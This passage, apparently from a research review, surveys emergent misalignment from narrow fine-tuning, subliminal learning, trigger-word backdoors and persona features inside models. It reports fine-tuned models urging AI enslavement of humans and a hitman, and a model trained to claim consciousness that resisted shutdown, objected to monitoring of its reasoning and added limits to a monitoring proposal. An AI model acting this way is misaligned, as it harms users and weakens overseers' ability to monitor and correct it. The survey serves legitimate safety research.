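The previous section suggested that value should spread more easily through links a model learned in pretraining than through new ones. The experiments with cheeses and sports teams suggest the opposite. The new link between cheese and America had some effect in several models, but Terry detected no effect from the old links between teams, regions and politics.

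This comparison does not settle the question, because the links differed in more than age. Thousands of documents stated the connection between the cheeses and America, and many of them also taught the model that it favoured America. Terry's examples named only a team, so the model had to supply the region and its politics. A fair test would use old and new links of the same length and strength, and would not attach a value to either end before fine-tuning.

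The word associations give some support to the earlier suggestion. Two models learned the same new associations equally well, but the one with better Chinese changed more on the questions on which the two countries differed. What a model knows from pretraining may therefore determine how far a value can spread through a new link, although Mandarin training could have produced the same difference.

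The cheese experiment is still the best candidate for a chain. The strongest evidence is the Llama interaction for America, because that calculation removes both the direct effect of the documents and the general effect of the cheese training. The same calculation gave no effect for affordability in Llama, so any chain through the cheeses depends on something about the value tied to them that the experiments have not identified.

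## Narrow fine-tuning that changes conduct broadly

In the cheese and sports team experiments, researchers chose a link between two things in advance and checked whether changing one affected the other. In the best-known examples of broad change, researchers trained a model on a narrow task, found that it behaved differently in unrelated conversations, and then had to work out what connected the task to the new behavior.

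### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that never mentioned security. Each reply was code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. In one example, the user asked for a function to copy a file, and the assistant wrote one that also let anyone on the computer alter the copy.

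After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks. It also gave hostile answers to ordinary questions, which was the original example of emergent misalignment. It claimed that AIs should enslave humans and told a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

Betley and colleagues measured the change in conduct by asking eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and having GPT-4o score each answer for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

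These rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers had selected the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The requested answer format matters too. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, misaligned answers became more common in every model trained on insecure code, including models that had seemed unaffected before.

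### Why it matters that the user asked for the code

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code. Another learned to comply with harmful requests that the original model would have refused, a change known as a *jailbreak*. A third learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws, for instance for a computer security class. None became broadly misaligned in the same way.

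The secure-code model rules out training on code in general as the cause. The class example is more informative because the model did not become hostile even though the replies it was trained on contained the same flaws. This suggests that learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause hostility.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. When a user asks for working code and gets a hidden flaw, the writer seems careless or malicious. Training can make such replies more probable by teaching the model to write flawed code, or by making all its answers more like a malicious writer's. The second change would also produce hostile answers to questions about husbands and world government. When the user has asked for flawed code, a helpful writer would give the same reply, so training on these examples doesn't favor a shift toward malicious answers.

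In this control, adding the request changed the implied motive, but it also put a distinctive cue in every example, so the model may have learned to misbehave only when that cue was present. In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger word. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes later work in which three common remedies for emergent misalignment reduced it but tied the remaining misalignment to particular contexts. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could ask the control model the eight questions in a conversation about a security class. If it stayed harmless there too, the motive would be the better explanation.

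Betley and colleagues also built a dataset that contained no code. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and asked it to continue lists of numbers, then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the 14,927 lists. The lists often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. Models trained on lists from an ordinary or a helpful assistant almost never did.

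### Bad advice and unlearned refusals

Later researchers fine-tuned models on harmful advice instead of insecure code. They had GPT-4o write the advice in reply to innocent questions about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and trained each model on one subject. Qwen2.5-32B then gave misaligned answers to the usual eight test questions 18% to 39% of the time, depending on the subject. The coding version of the same model had given misaligned answers 6% of the time after training on insecure code. A third of that model's answers were incoherent, compared with fewer than 1% after training on harmful advice.

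After the model was trained on sports advice, 90% of its misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. More blatantly bad advice also had a stronger effect. Training the model to tell people to eat a rusty nail for iron produced more misalignment than training it to recommend the wrong supplements, which fits the idea that the model generalises from how malicious the person giving the advice seems.

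The effect also appeared when the researchers retrained all the weights, so it does not depend on low-rank adapters. With full retraining, the rate reached 36% in Qwen2.5-14B. Gemma 3 12B was more resistant and needed three passes through the data to reach 10%.

The advice results are less surprising than the code result. Bad medical advice is already a way of harming the user, so a model trained on it has to generalize less to produce other kinds of harm.

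Removing a good behavior in one area can also weaken it in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety. They measured refusals in seven areas, including privacy, bias and medical or legal questions. Refusals fell in areas they had not targeted, and the effect was larger when the targeted area was safety. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas restored most of the lost refusals.

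This result, which Mushtaq and colleagues call emergent misalignment, is closer to a jailbreak that spreads. A model that stops refusing requests about privacy has become more compliant, whereas the insecure-code model produced harmful content that nobody had asked for and usually still refused explicitly harmful requests.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They wrote the beginnings of 240 sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power-seeking, and had each model complete each sentence three times. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10.

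Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on secure code and, separately, on insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. This comparison controls for drift because both versions learned from the same amount of code. They also repeated the training with a second random seed, which changes the random parts of a run.

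The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both seeds. These were DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored an average of 3.06 and 4.42 points lower than the secure version, and Qwen3-235B, which scored 1.02 and 1.21 points lower. Three more models showed the effect with one seed. Larger models were generally more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the drop in score, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion weights.

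This is good evidence that insecure code does not reliably misalign a model, but weaker evidence about narrow training in general. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. They note that the test's questions are about safety and harm, so part of this result may be the trained behaviour showing up again.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours with 3,202 test items, leaving out any item on the same subject as the training data. For all but one dataset, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. They reported each change as a share of the possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model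 always misbehaves.

| Model | Average change across datasets and behaviours |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |

These figures show no clear relation to size. That need not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose correlation came mainly from models larger than any in this table. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may come from its unusual design, which meant that the adapters left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged. Ministral's top score may be inflated, since the model also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not estimate how much results vary between runs.

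Their comparison of datasets is more useful for working out what spreads. On the usual eight questions, the models trained on insecure code scored 0.00, yet their answers had become more discriminatory, by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. If all these behaviours depended on a single internal feature, they should have risen and fallen together much more closely. Several features, or separate links from each kind of training data, would fit the results better.

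Some apparent effects may come from incidental properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models alternately on harmful and harmless examples. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found the results very sensitive to surface features of the datasets. Models had seemed to recover quickly when trained on harmless examples, but most of that speed disappeared once the harmful and harmless examples had replies of similar length.

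### When the change appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every five steps through about 40 steps of training. For each affected model, they found the last copy that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the insecure-code task. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point at step 8 with both seeds, while other models reached it as late as step 36.

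They therefore describe the effect as a product of overtraining. In five of seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped training before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the task performance. If a developer can't save intermediate copies, a lower learning rate may help. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its task performance and showed about three-quarters less misalignment.

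Betley and colleagues are less optimistic about stopping early. In their runs with a Qwen coding model, the secure and insecure versions began to differ after about 40 steps, and the probability of misaligned choices then rose steadily while performance on the task was still improving. A gradual rise is also a problem for the other account, because a copy with no significant difference may already have changed a little, and a more sensitive test might have found the change sooner. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's checks gives this worry some support. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, their early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, although the early-stopped DeepSeek copy did not.

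The order in which behaviours changed depended on how closely they were related to the task. Models trained on insecure code lost truthfulness more often than they became broadly misaligned, and their loss of truthfulness tracked their progress on the task more closely. In models trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared after 39% of the task had been learned, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. This pattern would be expected if value spread along a chain of associations, since it should weaken with each link, but also if the effect depended on similarity between the training examples and the test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) favours the second kind of explanation, treating the effect as ordinary generalisation from the training data.

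### Broad changes without harmful data

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by some of the same researchers, showed that the training data need not be harmful or even mention a value. The researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names when answering questions about birds. It then answered questions on other subjects as though it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a recent invention.

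Old bird names are common in old books, so a model can make them more probable by generally writing as those books' authors did. The explanation for insecure code is the same, except that it involves a motive instead of a historical period. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and could have been true of many people, but the model took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned.

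GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings while still calling itself an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that were absent from the examples.

The model now sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It objected to people monitoring its reasoning, asked for more autonomy and said that it deserved moral consideration. When a simulated user invited it to edit a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. It acted on these preferences only when invited and kept helping users, even with tasks it said it disliked. Some preferences hardly changed, including those about having a body and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

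Chua and colleagues also trained a model to say that it was running on a toaster, and its preferences did not change noticeably. Learning to make odd statements about itself is therefore not enough to explain the effect. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less.

The model may have inferred its new preferences from opinions it already held. In an informal test, a reader of the study asked the original GPT-4.1 how good or bad various treatments would be for an AI that was certainly conscious. On a scale from −5 to 5, it rated moral consideration at 5, deletion of the AI's weights at −4, monitoring of its reasoning at −2 and red-teaming at 0. Across the preferences, these ratings correlated at 0.77 with the changes Chua and colleagues found. This suggests that the original model already favoured protecting conscious AIs, and that the training only added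 the belief that it was conscious itself.

Role-play could produce the same pattern. When Chua and colleagues told the original model to act as if it were conscious, its stated preferences changed more than they did after fine-tuning.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

In all these cases, a person can at least guess how the training data led to the result. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, the data seems to contain no clue to the result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is given a *system prompt*, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it that it loves cats. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000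 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

Subliminal learning normally requires the teacher and student to start as copies of the same model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, explain this by supposing that an instruction about cats slightly changes how often the teacher writes certain numbers, through accidental connections in its weights. A student with the same connections can reproduce those numbers most easily by changing in the way the instruction changed the teacher. If the student has different connections, training on the same numbers does not move it toward that change.

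Hadley and Gultepe tested the idea by adding random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. If the preference had travelled through meaningful connections, such as the idea that cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This supports a large role for accidental connections, but it doesn't rule out a role for meaning in a model without added noise.

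Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that related preferences move together even here. They measured how far training on a teacher's numbers raised the probability of each possible answer:

gain = average of log( p_after(answer | question) / p_before(answer | question) )

Suppose a teacher model favors emerald, and its student outputs "emerald" 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, and "green" 4% of the time instead of 1%. The gain in log probability is log 2 (about 0.69) for emerald and log 4 (about 1.39) for green. Zhao and Zhong found that green could also gain more than emerald in real student models.

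Researchers compared 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities across several models and training methods. The teacher's own preference had the largest gain in only a quarter of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance, so the numbers carried specific but not very precise information. The other answers that gained were mostly from the same group, such as similar colours or cities in the same region.

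Zhao and Zhong found that related preferences tended to shift number frequencies in similar ways. Hadley and Gultepe's account gives no reason to expect that a teacher that loves lions and one that loves tigers will write similar numbers. The connections between preferences and numbers are therefore not entirely accidental. The pattern of links can preserve which colours are alike even if a single link between a colour and a number means nothing.

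Much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, reports a test in which researchers replaced every number in a small teacher model's lists with a random draw from the distribution of first numbers in the teacher's replies. This destroyed any pattern in the numbers' order, but the students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect. However, Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier work in which shuffling the numbers removed the effect, so the importance of order may depend on the model.

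Subliminal learning is also fragile. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-7B worked for only some animals. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe obtained preferences of almost 100% in the same model family with different settings.

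The student may also need a familiar context to show a learned preference. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. When the prompt called it Qwen, it named wolves in about 1%. The student had learned the preference only as part of a particular context, much as the insecure-code models were more hostile in answers that looked like code.

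### Preferences that pass through ordinary text

A preference can also pass between unrelated models when the training data consists of words. Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to answer everyday questions briefly while conveying a positive feeling about one of five subjects: Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that referred to the subject, first with about a hundred search patterns and then with a second model, which was told what to look for and checked every answer three times.

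They fine-tuned four models on the remaining data, including Qwen3 14B and OLMo 2 13B, which share no origin with Gemma. Before training, the models almost never named the chosen subject as their favourite leader, place or religion. Within 300 steps they did so regularly, and the Qwen model was about as susceptible as the Gemma model that had written the data. Training on answers written without a hidden subject had no such effect.

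The remaining text still carried traces of meaning. The data written in favour of New York contained repeated recommendations of public transport, and the data in favour of Stalin often contained the phrase "forging ahead". When a reader of the work explained the method to Claude Opus 4.5 and showed it samples, it identified three of the five subjects. In a separate test, the researchers told the model only that someone might have tampered with the data, and it identified one of those three.

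The models often came to favour a related subject instead of the intended one. Some models trained on the Stalin data favoured Lenin, some trained on the Catholic data favoured Eastern Orthodoxy, and some trained on the British data favoured Ireland. Filtering the data more strictly made these misses more common, presumably because the remaining hints still identified the general area but no longer the specific subject.

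Testing whether a preference transfers between model families therefore helps identify the link that carried it. Qwen and Gemma learned from similar human writing, so both can connect public transport with New York. But they do not share the arbitrary details of their weights, and numbers that depend on those details teach a preference only to models closely related to the teacher. The "evil" number lists may have used both kinds of link, because GPT-4o both wrote them and was trained on them. Training a model from another family on the same lists would show how much of the effect came from numbers like 666, whose associations any model could have learned.

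These results also complicate tests of chains of value that use documents written by a language model. If that model already favours the item at the end of the chain, the documents could pass on its preference independently of the link the experimenter planted.

### Looking for a middle term

To show that value has passed along a chain, an experimenter must add or remove the middle term, or one of its links, while keeping the rest of the training the same. None of these experiments does this. In most of them, though, the controls rule out drift, since secure code, toasters and ordinary numbers did not produce the changes.

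For insecure code, the obvious middle term is a malicious author, whom the model associates with both hidden flaws and hostile opinions. Requesting the code for a class weakens the link between the flaws and the author, and the hostility disappears, as a chain would predict. A shared representation predicts the same result, because if one internal feature for malice drives both behaviours, a request that makes the flaws innocent would leave that feature unchanged. Nobody has changed the other link, between the author and hostile opinions. One way would be to first teach some models that people who hide flaws in code hold an unusual but harmless opinion, then check whether insecure-code training makes only those models adopt it.

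The bird names could work through a similar intermediate concept, the nineteenth century, but the training didn't attach value to anything. The model inferred a setting and answered accordingly. This shows that one narrow cue can evoke many things associated with it. Value would need such links to spread along a chain of associations, but the result doesn't show that liking or disliking spreads this way.

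The consciousness experiment is closer to a chain. Its order resembles second-order conditioning, because the original model already favoured protecting conscious AIs (X) before the training linked the model itself (A) to them. Unlike the other results, the correlation of 0.77 relates the size of each change to an existing opinion about that particular treatment. However, it comes from one set of answers to one prompt, and nobody altered the opinions before training. If the effect is a chain, a model that first learned from documents that conscious AIs welcome being shut down should itself welcome shutdown after learning to call itself conscious.

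For subliminal learning, Zhao and Zhong roughly estimated the effect of a chain from preference to number to answer. They measured how much a preference changed the frequency of each number in the teacher's output. They also told the untrained model that it loved a number and recorded how readily it then named each colour or animal. Multiplying the two measures for each number and summing the products is close to the chain rule from the conditioning experiments. Across 12 settings, this estimate correlated at only −0.04 to 0.29 with the preferences students acquired. A simpler measure, which compared how two preferences changed the number frequencies and ignored any link from a number back to an answer, correlated at 0.28 to 0.72.

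That result counts against a chain in which the student comes to like certain numbers and then likes whatever is connected with them. It fits better with the idea that preferences for similar things change the model in similar ways. A chain through longer sequences remains possible, because the estimate used only the first number in each list, and telling a model that it loves a number may not reveal the link that training would use.

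## What measurements and interventions inside the model show

Researchers can test what connects training on a narrow task to broad misconduct more directly by studying a model's activations than by only reading its answers. They can add a suspected feature to a model that never had the harmful training, or remove it from one that did, and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### How to find a feature and test whether it matters

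Researchers can test a direction found from a difference of averages by steering, which adds it, or by *ablation*, which removes it:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the steering strength. The product h · v measures how far h lies along v. If an activation had only two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 would give (5, 4) and ablation would give (0, 4).

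If adding the direction (steering) makes an ordinary model misbehave, the direction is enough to cause misconduct, and if removing it (ablation) makes a misaligned model behave, the misconduct depended on it. Neither result implies the other, because a model may have several ways to produce the same answers. Steering strongly in any direction can damage a model, so researchers check that the answers stay coherent and repeat the test with random directions.

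A difference of averages can only find what the researcher thought to compare. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this limit by learning a long list of candidate features from the activations themselves. It is a small separate network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions on the list:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training keeps almost all the a's at zero for any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

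### Features that resemble a character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, picked 1,000 features that had become more active, and steered the original model with each. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

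The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", was most active in pretraining documents on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

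The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. They suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented, because a score carries much less information than a written answer.

That something involved more than one feature. Several of the ten concerned sarcasm or satire, and they had different effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a satire feature caused factual errors. Models trained on different data also had different active features, and the insecure-code model differed most from the rest.

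Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. They chose about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested harm, deception or safety, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when used to steer the model. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. As a control, they steered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen with random features that had changed during fine-tuning. On average, these produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

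A feature that can cause misalignment is not always the one through which fine-tuning causes it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably repair the fine-tuned models, and the features that changed most in fine-tuning did not have the strongest effects. Steering an ordinary model with a feature is therefore weak evidence about how a particular training run changed it, unless subtracting that feature also repairs the fine-tuned model.

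Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on stories about villains apparently has less effect than training on answers written in a villain's voice, although the model-written phrasing may also have mattered.

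### Whether different datasets lead to the same direction

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned separately on different harmful datasets converged on the same direction for general misalignment, and that the researchers could use this direction to control the misconduct. We would expect this convergence if one shared representation lies behind emergent misalignment.

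Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also looked for shared components in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

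Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 51% to 13% for the finance copy, from 42% to 11% for sports and from 39% to 23% for medicine. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little or no effect. Outputs of the three shared heads from one copy could also restore much of those heads' effect in another.

The copies look similar partly because Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical copy had written. The fall in misaligned answers is better evidence because the copies wrote those answers themselves, but it comes from only nine prompts.

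*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested a wider range of data and found that the convergence has limits. The researchers compared directions from models trained on advice, insecure code, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the advice and taste data as programming tasks with the same content.

| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine between directions |
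|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions match when the datasets have a similar format, even if one contains harmful advice and the other only odd tastes. The match may therefore come partly from a shared way of answering questions.

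The difference between the two models' directions also affected behaviour. After training on medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The rate would not have risen if a single direction accounted for all emergent misalignment.

Some directions inside a model still affect its behavior after harmful training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an honesty direction taken from Llama 3.3 70B before the model was trained on risky financial advice. Steering the trained model along this direction raised honesty above the original level, but misaligned answers fell only from 41% to between 21% and 24%. Much of the model's misconduct did not depend on the honesty direction.

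### Why the general solution costs less than the narrow one

A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by becoming harmful in general or by becoming harmful only about medicine. The training data contains only medical questions, so nothing in it penalises the general solution. This explains how broad misalignment is possible, but not why training produces it.

Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution fitted the training data with a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood small disturbances better. One likely reason is that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions as well as answer them badly, while the general solution needs only one change.

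The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data, which suggests that pretraining had already made it important. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a related result for Qwen2.5-14B, where moving the weights along directions linked to misaligned characters raised the loss about seven times as steeply as moving them along random ones. A weak effect on the loss therefore doesn't explain why fine-tuning moves the weights along these directions.

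To obtain the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues penalised changes in the model's other answers. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In one common form, the training minimises

total loss = loss on the bad advice + λ × KL

KL = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is a prompt on another subject, the sum runs over the possible answers y, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. As before, π is the model in training and π₀ the original. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a harmless one 99% of the time. If training changes this to 20% and 80%, the KL divergence is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.99), or about 0.43.

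Suppose that the general solution has a training loss of 1.00 and a KL divergence of 0.43, and the narrow one has 1.05 and 0.02. Without the penalty, the general solution's loss is lower by 0.05. With λ at 1, the totals are 1.43 and 1.07, so the narrow solution has the lower loss. If researchers then removed the penalty and continued training, the general solution would again have the lower loss. If the explanation is right, the model would then move back towards general misalignment, unless every route there first raised the loss.

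A model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally harmful, so the two behaviours do not have to depend on one feature. This narrow solution counts against the strongest version of the shared-representation account. Training still tends to produce models that use a common feature, because that is the easier way to fit the data.

### The persona selection model

This doesn't explain why general harmfulness is so easy to learn. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to represent many characters in pretraining, because predicting stories and forum threads requires modeling the people in them. In their account, later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Each training example makes the Assistant more like someone who would give that answer to that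 question.

This resembles updating a belief with Bayes' rule. Suppose the Assistant is malicious with a probability of 1% and otherwise helpful, and that a malicious programmer hides a flaw in 50% of programs and a helpful one leaves a flaw in 1%. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%

After a second, the probability is 96%. But if the user asks for the flaw, both kinds of programmer are equally likely to supply it, so the probability stays at 1%.

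The best argument for this view is that it accounts for results that otherwise have little in common. Models gave hostile answers after training on insecure code and nineteenth-century answers after training on old bird names, but they stayed harmless when the users in the training data had asked for the insecure code. The view also accounts for an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown this behavior.

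GPT-4o's toxic persona feature comes from its pretraining data, where the feature responds to characters in texts. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are similar patterns of activity that control traits such as flattery. Marks and colleagues report that the same patterns mediate changes caused by prompts and by training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested for such a structure before any harmful training. The researcher ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The researcher found the main directions of this difference separately for four subjects, including code. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where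 1 is a complete match and random directions would score 0.0008. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time.

The persona account explains results more easily than it predicts them. Insecure code could come from someone malicious, careless or sarcastic, and each of these people would behave differently in other situations. Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that form later, which would make the evidence that models reuse characters from pretraining look stronger than it is.

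*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* challenges the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil character, because the fine-tuned models behaved differently from models told to be evil. The researchers measured how far each test prompt was from the insecure-code training data in activation space. Fine-tuned models were more harmful on closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harm. For models told to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

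The correlations behind that average vary widely. For the four models told to be evil, they were −0.66, −0.28, −0.08 and 0.69. The −0.66 was for Olmo, whose fine-tuned version had a correlation of −0.65. The result rules out a complete change of character that applies equally everywhere, but not a character that the model adopts more readily in conversations resembling its training.

The requested-flaw control may also be less reliable than it first appeared. In Qwen2.5-14B, the first step of training on insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, as the persona account predicts. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 5% to 8% of the time.

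### Overlapping features and shared tokens

Two rival accounts don't involve a character. One is based on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so strengthening one feature partly strengthens others. According to a summary by Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that training data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones.

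If training moves the activations 10 units along a direction for careless advice, and a toxic direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it, the activations also move 3 units along the toxic direction. This can happen even if no document connects careless advice with toxic speech. But features may also overlap because texts often mention them together, in which case the overlap is how the network stores a learned association. Comparing models pretrained on the same text from different random starting points would help distinguish the two cases, since learned overlaps should recur across the models, unlike accidental ones.

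The other account is the *piggyback hypothesis*, proposed by Zhao, Wu and colleagues in 2026, in which a trained behaviour becomes attached to tokens that all prompts share. A chat model receives the same markers around every user's message, so a behaviour attached to them during training on medicine would also appear in conversations about politics. If the hypothesis is right, limiting what the model learns from the shared tokens during training should reduce the spread, even without intervening on any persona feature.

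Small changes to prompts have surprisingly large effects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight usual test questions, which barely changed their meaning. Harm scores for different versions of the same question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100. A character's values alone would not explain that variation. The result is consistent with the behaviour depending partly on particular tokens, but it doesn't show that the shared tokens are the ones that matter.

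### When moral worth distorts other judgements

A shared representation can also affect judgements without any harmful fine-tuning. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, with four versions for each action containing increasing numbers of grammatical errors.

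People's moral and grammatical ratings were nearly uncorrelated, at 0.05, while Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.8 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children and 9.3 to one about paying for clean water.

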